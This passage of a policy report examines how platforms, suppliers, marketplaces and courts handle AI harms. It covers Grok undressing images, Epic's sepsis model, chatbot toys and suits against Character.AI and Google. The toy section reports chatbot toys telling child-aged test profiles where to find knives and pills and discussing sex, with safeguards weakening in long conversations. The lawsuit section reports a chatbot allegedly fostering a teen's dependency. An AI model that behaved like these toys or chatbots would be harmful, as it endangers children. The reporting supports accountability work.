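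X's record arguably supports delivering AI through large platforms. Outsiders noticed the abuse within days, regulators knew whom to contact, and X introduced restrictions soon after Ofcom wrote to it. It is hard to know how much Ofcom influenced the restrictions, since X also faced a public outcry and investigations in other countries. But no regulator could have put the same pressure on 64 app makers at once.

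The opposing reading rests on what happened afterwards. Almost a year after the images appeared, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had decided whether X broke the law or fined it over Grok. The Act's extra duties had not made X assess Grok beforehand. If a platform can release such a feature, restrict it in stages and still face no penalty after 11 months, the threat of a large fine may do little to make the next platform more careful.

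X's size made the harm easier to discover and to partly correct, but so far it has not made the harm easier to punish. Small makers of undressing apps are also hard to punish, but they depend on distributors that can remove their apps without waiting for a court. The European Commission seems to have recognised this. On the day the EU ban took effect, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Those questions rely on the Digital Services Act, so the Act's duties for very large platforms may prove more useful against the small apps than they have been against X.

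## Hospital AI supplied by the dominant records company

Most American hospitals get at least some of their AI from the company that supplies their electronic health record, the software in which staff write notes, order tests and look up results. The largest of these companies, Epic Systems, had a 53 per cent share of US hospitals in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Epic dominated this market before generative AI existed, so it is an incumbent platform, although its customers are hospitals rather than the public.

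The company's best-studied AI tool predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool is an older kind of statistical model that produces a score, not text. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and it had been in use for about three years before independent researchers reported that it performed poorly at one of them.

### Switching on a tool and buying one

A prediction tool needs a constant supply of patient data. Epic's software already holds patients' blood test results, vital signs and prescriptions, so a hospital can use Epic's sepsis score without sending data to anyone new. The score can also appear in the chart that staff already have open. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes for every patient, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

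Epic trains its tools on data from a small number of hospitals, as Patel, Crusco and colleagues explain in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). A hospital can use a tool unchanged or first adjust it to its own patients, which is called localisation.

Using a startup's AI takes more work for the hospital, which has to sign a separate contract covering patient privacy, check the company's security and connect its software to the health record. The connection may depend on the records company, which may sell a competing tool. Richwine and colleagues cite suggestions that records companies can restrict or ease the use of other suppliers' AI, and argue that standard interfaces would make competition fairer.

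These extra steps take time and money, but each gives someone at the hospital a reason to ask whether the tool works. A hospital can test a tool from its records supplier just as thoroughly, but fewer occasions force it to.

### How many hospitals test their tools

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their software every year. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper. Their findings on use and testing are cited here from a University of Minnesota summary, and the information on where the tools came from is from MedTech Dive. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) covers testing in 2024.

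| Survey year | Hospitals using predictive AI | Users with tools from their records supplier | Users testing locally for accuracy | Users testing locally for bias | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 65% | 79% | 61% | 44% | University of Minnesota, MedTech Dive |
| 2024 | 71% | 78% | 66% | 53% | Richwine and colleagues, Everson and colleagues |
| 2025 | 69% | 74% | Not reported | Not reported | Richwine and colleagues |

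The small fall in use in 2025 is probably due to a change in how the survey asked its questions. The 2024 testing figures count hospitals that tested most or all of their models. A third of the hospitals using predictive AI did not test that many for accuracy or bias, and did not monitor most of their models after introducing them.

In the 2024 survey, 80 per cent of hospitals using the market leader's records software checked most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 52 per cent of other hospitals. The difference may have more to do with money and staff than with the supplier. Only 41 per cent of independent hospitals did these checks, compared with 76 per cent of hospitals that belonged to a larger group. MedTech Dive also reported that hospitals which built their own models were more likely to test. A small hospital that takes a ready-made tool and has no data scientists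 may therefore depend entirely on the supplier's tests.

These answers are self-reported, and about half of the hospitals surveyed did not reply. "Testing" could mean a year-long study or a few hours of checks in a spreadsheet.

Hospitals that buy predictive AI from their records company also seem to adopt generative AI sooner as a result. In 2024, 48 per cent of them already had generative AI built into their records, compared with 12 per cent of hospitals that got predictive AI only from other sources. Hospitals that did all three kinds of check were as likely to be planning to introduce generative AI as to be using it already. Those that did only one were much more likely to be using it than planning to, perhaps because careful hospitals take longer to introduce it.

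### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released the sepsis model in 2018. It had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who will develop sepsis than to one who won't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

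In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUROC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed two-thirds of these cases (1,709). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, but patients had sepsis in only about 843 of them. Staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

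Some news reports described the main figure incorrectly. Tech Brew (2021), for example, wrote that the model was "only correct 63% of the time", but the figure is an AUROC, not the percentage of correct answers. A useless model that never raised an alert would have been correct for 93 per cent of these stays, because only 7 per cent involved sepsis.

Doctors also diagnose sepsis without the model, so the 1,709 patients it missed did not necessarily go untreated. A better measure of its usefulness is how often it flagged sepsis that doctors had not noticed. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7 per cent of all sepsis cases. The researchers did not measure whether anyone died because of a missed case or a false alarm.

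Epic and Michigan got such different results mainly because they defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, and the model used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, and the model's score rises at 12.15, the rise partly reflects the doctor's suspicion, even though it may look as if the model detected sepsis on its own. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

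Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition, but that definition was not the one that mattered to patients. In the economists' model, a company that can pay for accidents spends more on preventing them. Epic's large dataset fits that prediction, but more data could not correct a poor definition of what Epic's model was supposed to predict.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

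Hospital staff saw the model's alerts every day, but only one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that a clinician in this position cannot judge how a model performs across a whole population. A nurse can recognise a false alarm but cannot tell whether 50 or 90 per cent of alerts are false. Missed cases are even harder to notice, because the model issues no alert.

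Outsiders could not easily check Epic's claims either. The model was proprietary, and Patel and colleagues note that only people with access through an institution can read the documents in which Epic reports its models' performance. Hospitals had the data to test the model, since they held both its scores and the patients' later diagnoses, but they needed someone with the time and expertise to compare them.

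Epic disputed the Michigan result, saying the researchers had not done the validation and tuning that a hospital needs before using the model, Tech Brew reported. Epic also pointed to the choice of alert threshold, according to Healthcare IT News. A hospital can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms or lower it to catch more cases, but neither changes the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold, so a better threshold could not have raised it from 0.63 to 0.76.

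Epic's reply also placed much of the responsibility on hospitals. They did have some control over how the model ran, and in 2022 Epic again stressed that customers could tailor it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. But if a tool is unsafe without local tuning, its supplier has good reason to require that tuning before switching it on.

Later studies confirmed that Michigan was not an exception. Across nine other hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It did worst at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common. Patel and colleagues combined these results with two Michigan studies and did the same for Epic's other tools:

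| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Average AUROC in independent studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Epic's figure was higher every time, though the difference was negligible for the deterioration tool, which had the most independent studies. Performance also varied widely between hospitals, so a hospital can't tell from even an accurate national average how well a tool will work on its own patients.

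### The second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022, 17 months after the Michigan study appeared. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), each hospital now trains the model on its own patients, and the model predicts sepsis as defined by an international consensus instead of by billing codes.

Independent testing was slow again. Patel and colleagues, who searched for studies up to August 2025, knew of only one published validation of Epic's updated models, a 2025 study in an emergency department. In February 2026, more than three years after the new sepsis model was released, Wong and colleagues published the first large study of it at several health systems. Wong and Singh had both worked on the 2021 study, so they were not new critics, but they were unlikely to be lenient.

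The study covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new model produced the alerts while the old one ran silently in the background, so the two could be compared on the same patients. The new model did better at all four systems, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old model.

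That still means roughly three to seven patients are flagged wrongly for every one flagged correctly. To find patients who will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found a similar problem. The new model had an AUROC of 0.86 when the researchers judged it once per patient, but only 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. It may be good at identifying which patients are at risk of sepsis during a stay but much worse at predicting when it will develop.

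The new model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless the result of a common blood test is available. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then, 10 to 30 per cent of cases depending on the health system. The published accuracy therefore does not apply to some of the patients who became ill fastest. The study also did not measure whether the model saved lives.

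Local settings matter just as much when the records company supplies the AI. The University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 to catch 60 per cent of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could catch the same share with a threshold of 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

Localisation may also be difficult for small hospitals. Epic recommends using records from at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits. A hospital with 10,000 visits a year would need three and a half years of records, and its patients and treatments might have changed in that time. All four health systems in the study had localised the model, so their results don't show how well it works without localisation.

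### Software that writes the doctor's notes

Epic had less of a head start in AI note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the medical note. Richwine and colleagues found that 73 per cent of hospitals used them in 2025, making them the most common use of AI in the survey. Epic launched its own in 2026, after many hospitals had chosen another company's.

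Among hospitals using any generative AI, 85 per cent had tools from outside suppliers and 61 per cent had tools from their records company. For predictive AI, more hospitals had tools from their records company than from outside suppliers. Richwine and colleagues suggest that generative tools depend less than predictive ones on the structured data in the health record. An AI scribe works mainly from a recording, so a startup can build a good one without access to years of blood test results.

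However, not all outside suppliers are startups. Nuance DAX Copilot, one of the survey's examples of generative AI, is a Microsoft product. Hospitals also tend to choose their records company's AI when the text belongs inside its software. Of the hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77 per cent relied on their records company alone, as did 67 per cent of those using it for discharge summaries. Epic could gain the same advantage in note-taking if a finished note needs no copying between systems. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* describes similar competition in sepsis prediction, where startups are now testing rivals to Epic's new version.

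It is unclear whether Epic's scribe or a startup's makes fewer dangerous mistakes. Richwine and colleagues counted users rather than errors, and the scribe research they cite covers adoption, clinicians' time and burnout. A proper comparison would require running the same recorded consultations through each product and counting what it left out or invented.

Errors in notes should be easier to notice than errors in sepsis scores, because the doctor was in the room. If the draft lists no allergies and the patient has just mentioned one to penicillin, the doctor can correct it. But catching such errors requires reading the draft closely, which takes time, and hospitals buy scribes to save time on notes. That conflict remains when the scribe comes from a large supplier.

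### What suppliers have to disclose

From 1 January 2025, a US federal rule required companies with government-certified records software to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they supplied with it. They had to describe each tool's intended use, the data behind it and how they tested its accuracy and fairness. They also had to describe any testing on data from elsewhere and say who did it. The rule did not set a minimum accuracy, and it did not directly cover startups that sold their tools separately and had no certified software.

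Such a rule might have helped with the first sepsis model. Hospitals already had Epic's AUROC, but an expert could have spotted warning signs in a description of how Epic defined sepsis, and almost anyone would have been concerned by a blank entry for independent testing. Small hospitals would have benefited less, since they may have nobody to interpret the information. Outside researchers could still have had trouble getting it, because the disclosure went to customers.

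In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut to its health software rules. Hospitals can still ask for the same information when they negotiate a contract. A large hospital group has some bargaining power with Epic, but a single rural hospital has very little.

### Whether one supplier helped

The fault was easier to establish because the hospitals shared one model. The Michigan researchers' result was immediately relevant to hundreds of hospitals, and other researchers could repeat the test on the same product. If 50 startups had each supplied ten hospitals, researchers would have had to study 50 models, and many of those models might never have been independently tested.

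Hundreds of hospitals could also have checked the tool, but very few published anything. Two of the three studies that Patel and colleagues could combine came from the University of Michigan. Each hospital may have assumed that such a widely used tool had already passed a test elsewhere. A startup without Epic's reputation might have had to prove more before its first sale.

Epic, the shared supplier, did even less to speed up the correction. Some hospitals turned off the alerts, STAT reported, but Epic did not withdraw the old model. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still using the original. That was four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after Epic released a replacement.

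Some of those organisations may have had good reasons to keep the old model. It reached an AUROC of 0.84 at one of the four health systems in the 2026 study, and some hospitals may not have enough patients to train the new one. Google could remove a button from Google Earth overnight because nobody's treatment depended on it. If Epic had replaced the sepsis model everywhere at once, it would have put a new clinical tool into hospitals that had not tested it. Epic could still have set a date for retiring the old version and helped smaller customers to switch.

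This case can't show whether a startup would have done better, because no startup's sepsis model was used on the same scale. Wong and colleagues mention three other models with better reported results than Epic's new version, but those results come from separate studies of different patients. A faulty model from a small supplier would have reached fewer hospitals. Epic's failure was correlated across hospitals, although its severity varied.

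The number of patients the model harmed is unknown. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the model's errors as a single incident, just as it would list a fault in one hospital.

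## AI toys: small makers, one large marketplace and a few model suppliers

Small companies make many of the talking toys on sale, but they usually rent the language model from a larger company and often sell through Amazon. Either the model supplier or Amazon can cut them off, much as Apple and Google removed undressing apps from their stores. In November 2025, OpenAI cut off the maker of a teddy bear that had discussed sex with testers. A year later, Amazon removed most chatbot toys for children from its site and said brands now needed its approval in advance.

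### How a toy holds a conversation

Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, contains a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. When a child speaks, the toy sends the words to a language model and plays back the reply. Mattel's Hello Barbie also talked to children over the internet in 2015, but writers had scripted all the doll's lines. A language model generates a new answer each time, so nobody can check every answer before the toy goes on sale.

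FoloToy used OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model on a web page, according to *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the annual toy-safety report of the US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), an American consumer group (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Curio, which sells a stuffed rocket named Grok (unrelated to xAI's chatbot), mentioned OpenAI and Perplexity only in its fine print. The maker of the Miko 3 robot did not name a model on the product page or packaging. A parent who hears about a fault in one model may therefore not know whether it affects their child's toy.

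OpenAI says ChatGPT is not for children under 13, but it lets other companies build children's products with the same technology if they protect minors from unsuitable content. It told PIRG that it offers tools for detecting such content and monitors how customers use its models. In March 2026, PIRG tried signing up as a developer with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Futurism reported that only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors, while the others asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that acted as teddy bears, each in less than 15 minutes.

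With so little to stop them, many companies have started making AI toys. Murray and colleagues put the number in China alone at more than 1,500. Far fewer companies supply the models. Da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG found over 20 toys that used OpenAI's models.

### What the toys told testers

PIRG bought four toys for its 2025 report, but one could not stay online long enough to test. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous objects, drugs, sex and violence, in brief exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to 5 on Miko 3 and Curio's rocket, but Kumma had no age setting.

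Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to avoid adult subjects or refer the child to a grown-up. Kumma did much worse in long conversations. When a researcher mentioned sexual kinks, it explained several, asked which sounded most fun, and then raised other sexual topics itself. PIRG acknowledges that a young child is unlikely to ask such questions.

OpenAI had warned publicly in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so FoloToy could have known to test for this. In a statement published by Fairplay, an American group that campaigns on children's products, PIRG's R.J. Cross said makers could easily have spotted many of the faults if they had looked harder.

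Toys that share a model supplier may share a weakness, but the maker's design can contain it or make it worse. Curio's rocket also seemed to use OpenAI's technology, yet it kept to its limits in long conversations. Miko 3 forgot most of what testers said from one question to the next, which made its conversations duller but less likely to drift. Changing the model did not make Kumma safe, since it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match when it ran on a model from the French company Mistral.

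PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, including four it had tested the year before. The results below come from Murray and colleagues, Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) and Giella's *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026).

| Toy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FoloToy's Kumma | Told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and discussed sex at length | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
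| Miko 3 | Told testers where to find matches and plastic bags, and sometimes protested when they wanted to leave | Protested less often, and parents could turn the chatbot off |
| Curio's Grok | Refused most questions about dangerous objects, but suggested where to find plastic bags | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
| Alilo's Smart AI Bunny | Gave sexually explicit answers | Did so again, and told testers where to find bleach and knives |

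Alilo, which markets its bunny for children as young as 3, had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first failure. A toy new to the results, the $120 GoLabs AI Panda, also gave sexually explicit answers and listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, the weakness OpenAI had described 15 months earlier. In its own test, NBC News got a plush cat from Contixo to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026).

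These tests show what a toy can do but don't measure how often a child will encounter it. The researchers were adults looking for failures, and the same question could get a different answer the next time. Testers also disagree about what makes a toy safe. Miko says PIRG's 2026 report credited it with the most consistent guardrails. But Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), which covered Miko 3 and two other toys, rated the overall risk "Unacceptable", partly because the toys encourage children to become emotionally attached.

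### FoloToy's withdrawal and return

PIRG published its first report on 13 November 2025, and by the next day FoloToy had taken Kumma off its website, the South China Morning Post reported. OpenAI confirmed on 14 November that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma but then stopped selling all its products, according to Futurism.

A small company therefore withdrew a product about as quickly as Google withdrew its satellite-image generator. FoloToy said it was the only one of the three startups in the report to suspend sales, according to MustShareNews' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*. But its bear had done worst in the tests, and the company lost its main model supplier at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the suspension was voluntary.

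The withdrawal lasted about ten days. FoloToy began restoring sales after what it called a week of "rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement" of its safety features. Cross thought a week seemed short, but said it mattered more whether the toys now behaved better.

Kumma returned at the same price with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. But Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* found that owners could also choose two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's latest model. Both reports could be right, because Kumma had always offered a choice of models. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered when asked whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension.

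FoloToy seems to have switched models within days. OpenAI could stop supplying the model for the bear but could not keep the bear off the market. The suspension also did not affect other toys. Futurism found several teddy bears still on Amazon that sellers claimed used ChatGPT or another OpenAI model. OpenAI may not have known about them, and some of the claims may have been false.

Stopping sales did not protect families who already owned a Kumma, but the bear got its answers over the internet, so FoloToy could change its behaviour without a recall. Landymore's *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market* reports that the company said it had introduced stronger safety rules through its cloud system, and these should have reached older bears too. PIRG's better results in 2026 suggest that the changes worked, at least on the bear it tested. Until FoloToy made those changes, a bear at home could presumably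 still use Mistral's model, even after OpenAI had cut off access to its own.

### From removing single toys to approving brands

Amazon was already checking toys before it had a rule for AI. Michelle_Amazon's *Toy Sellers Alert*, a post on the company's seller forum, announced that from 3 September 2025 all children's toys in its US and Canadian stores would need annual testing or a document check by an approved organisation, to enforce existing safety standards. Those standards cover hazards such as lead and choking, so a toy bear could pass every required test and still tell a child where to find knives. Tangermann notes that no rules yet governed what a toy's chatbot could discuss.

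In 2026 Amazon went from removing individual toys to restricting the whole category:

- **By 20 November:** Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had removed the toys that PIRG flagged, according to Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*.
- **23 November:** More than 155 child-safety groups and experts, including Fairplay, asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. The coalition had found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Amazon replied that it required sellers to obey the law.
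- **2 December:** Fairplay announced that Amazon had removed most chatbot toys aimed at children.
- **By 3 December:** Amazon had told NBC News that brands selling AI toys "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements", according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026).

Amazon removed toys from Alilo and GoLabs, which had failed PIRG's tests, but also from Miko, which had done well. It seems to have removed the whole category first and left brands to show that they should be reinstated. This is quicker than testing more than 50 toys individually, but careful makers lose their Christmas sales on Amazon along with careless ones.

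Some toys stayed on sale, as did AI companions marketed to adults. Fairplay's Rachel Franz warned that manufacturers might find loopholes. The age label may be one, since the coalition had found many listings that promoted toys for children as young as 3 but gave an age setting of 16 to 18.

Amazon also had a legal reason to act. California had passed a four-year ban on certain chatbot toys for under-16s, starting on 1 January 2027, and New York's five-year ban, for children aged 12 and younger, begins on 22 February. Amazon said it would stop selling the toys in California when that state's ban started, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. Its wider removal came over a year after PIRG's first report but only a month before the California ban, so it is weak evidence that a marketplace will do this without pressure from lawmakers.

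| Company | What it controlled | What it did | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy maker (FoloToy) | The choice of models, the toy's safety rules and its own sales | Paused sales, then changed the safety rules and the model | Inspect how the provider had trained the model |
| Model provider (OpenAI) | Access to its own models | Suspended FoloToy | Stop the bear from using another company's model |
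| Marketplace (Amazon) | Which toys it listed | Removed most children's chatbot toys and required approval | Repair toys in homes or stop sales elsewhere |

The coalition had also asked Amazon and eBay to warn families who had already bought the toys and to offer them refunds. Amazon's statement covered only which brands could sell, so a family with an Alilo bunny still depends on Alilo to fix it.

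### What a private gatekeeper can and cannot do

A toy maker that can no longer sell on Amazon can try to sell elsewhere. eBay had not followed Amazon by 3 December, although Walmart told Giella that it blocks children's AI toys that lack the certification it requires. FoloToy sold Kumma through its own website, so Amazon's rule would not have stopped those sales. Still, few other shops can offer a small maker as many customers as Amazon, and moving to one probably hurts more than changing models did.

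Amazon can also act against sellers that regulators struggle to reach. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) cannot automatically order a recall, so it usually depends on the company to cooperate. When a Chinese seller refused to recall a teething toy that could choke a child, the CPSC issued a public warning. A marketplace can remove such a toy without the seller's agreement. But Amazon had carried the teething toy from February 2024 to March 2026, including for about six months after its new testing rule for toys began.

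*Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) compares Amazon's new screening to the checks it might make on fire extinguishers and life jackets. A chatbot toy is harder to approve than a life jacket because it can change after testing. Its maker can switch to another model the day after Amazon approves the toy, or may have to if the provider retires the old one. Amazon would need to repeat its tests after each change and run test conversations long enough for the safeguards to weaken.

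Franz said it was unclear how Amazon would approve toys and called for an open process involving experts on child development. Without one, parents can't tell whether an approved toy was tested at length with difficult questions or its seller only filled in a form. Until now, OpenAI and Amazon had the power to remove these toys but acted only after outside groups without that power published test results. Amazon's rule could combine testing with the power to remove toys, but only if Amazon tests the toys itself or requires independent testing.

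Amazon may also have commercial reasons to approve or reject a toy. It earns money from the toys it sells, and its voice assistant, Alexa, has powered some earlier smart toys, so a maker seeking approval could be a competitor. Nothing suggests that this influenced the removals in December. But Amazon could shut out a toy maker as Meta shut other assistants out of WhatsApp.

Consumer advocates quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) argue that companies should not decide whether toys are safe, and want more states to ban AI toys. A ban can cover every shop in a state rather than one marketplace, but it also keeps out toys that improve. Kumma, for example, had the worst result in PIRG's 2025 report but cut off the same kind of conversation a year later.

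## Character.AI, Google and OpenAI in court: who pays for harm

Toy makers and app stores acted after outsiders published tests. Since 2024, American families have instead sued the companies behind chatbots that they blame for suicides and other harm to their children. If the theory of the judgment-proof firm is right, these families will look for a defendant that can pay, and companies with money to lose will become more careful. Google, which had hired the founders of the startup Character.AI, settled alongside it in 2026. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy before a jury decided whether it was responsible. OpenAI now faces more than a dozen suits.

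### What a family has to prove

The traditional claim is *negligence*. The injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused the injury. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) illustrates *strict liability* with the example of a tiger, whose owner is liable in many places if it hurts someone, whatever precautions the owner took.

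*Product liability* is the law on defective products, including those with manufacturing errors, unsafe designs or missing warnings. In many US states, a claimant can win by showing that the design was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, even if the maker was careful. But the claimant must still prove the defect and its link to the injury, so this rule is less strict than the one for tiger owners.

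It is unclear whether a chatbot is a product under liability law. In 1991 a US appeal court ruled on a case brought by readers who had fallen seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It refused to apply product liability because their complaint was about the book's ideas. Courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them more like an instrument than a book. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it gives an opinion, but its age checks, memory and warnings are design choices like those in any other product.

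US courts have also not settled whether Section 230, a 1996 law, protects companies from liability for what their AI models write. The law protects online services from most liability for material that someone else provides, so Facebook is generally not liable for a user's defamatory post. It does not protect a company that creates the material, even in part. Meta's own model generates Meta AI's answers, which suggests that Section 230 does not cover them. Companies can argue that the model is responding to a user's prompt and drawing on text by other people. Character.AI is an especially difficult case because users invent many of its characters, but the company's model writes what the characters say.

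### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on its chatbots, that some of their conversations were sexual, and that the company had released a product it knew could harm children.

Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas. Both had worked on chatbots at Google before leaving to start the company, and they returned in 2024 under a deal valued at about $2.7 billion. The deal prompted the families to name Google as a defendant, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. Google said it was separate from Character.AI and had never designed or managed the app.

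In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true and asks only whether they would justify a claim. Conway made three decisions that matter for other AI companies:

- **Product:** Garcia could treat the app as a product as far as she was complaining about its design, such as its lack of age checks, and not about the ideas in the conversations.
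- **Speech:** Character.AI had argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech barred the claims. Conway was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.
- **Supplier:** Garcia could pursue Google as the maker of a component, because she alleged that it had helped to build its models into the app.

The third decision matters most for small deployers. If other courts agree, a large company that helps build its technology into a startup's product could be liable for that product. Merely renting out a model might not make it liable.

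The ruling did not decide how Section 230 applies, because Character.AI had based its defense on free speech instead. Other families filed similar cases, and three more complaints in September 2025 again named both Character.AI and Google, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle, as Nolan reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. Character.AI settled five cases in all. The companies did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much the families received or whether Google paid most of it.

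The settlement also left the main legal questions open. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her ruling is still useful to later claimants, but other judges don't have to follow it. Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasted the two companies with social media firms weeks away from trial over similar claims.

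### What was left when the startup went bankrupt

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its court filings it blamed high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and its dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). But it also said the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs, as Koebler reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). The lawsuits contributed to its failure but were not the only cause.

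Character.AI was worth $1 billion in 2023. When it filed for bankruptcy, it had assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). On 2 December it announced that a buyer would pay just over $32 million for the platform and that Disney would pay $20 million, mainly to license some of Character.AI's technology (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A judge was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December.

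The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The buyer would then get the platform without the seller's debts, and people with unpaid claims would share the proceeds with other creditors. This matters to anyone who had not settled before October. For example, the law firm Gibbs Mura filed a new case on 13 August, according to its page *Character.AI Lawsuits for Child and Teen Harm*. If creditors' valid claims came to $200 million and the sales left $50 million after costs, each creditor would receive a quarter of what they were owed.

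Character.AI came to look much like a judgment-proof firm, although it did not start as one. Google's 2024 deal with the company was worth about 50 times what the company's assets sold for two years later. The product's creators went to Google, which could pay for almost any injury, but the users stayed with Character.AI, which could not. Suing Google was the obvious response, and it at least produced a settlement.

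Character.AI's bankruptcy gave regulators some influence over safety. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The sale announced in December excludes the accounts and data of users under 18.

### OpenAI, Meta and the orders to seven companies

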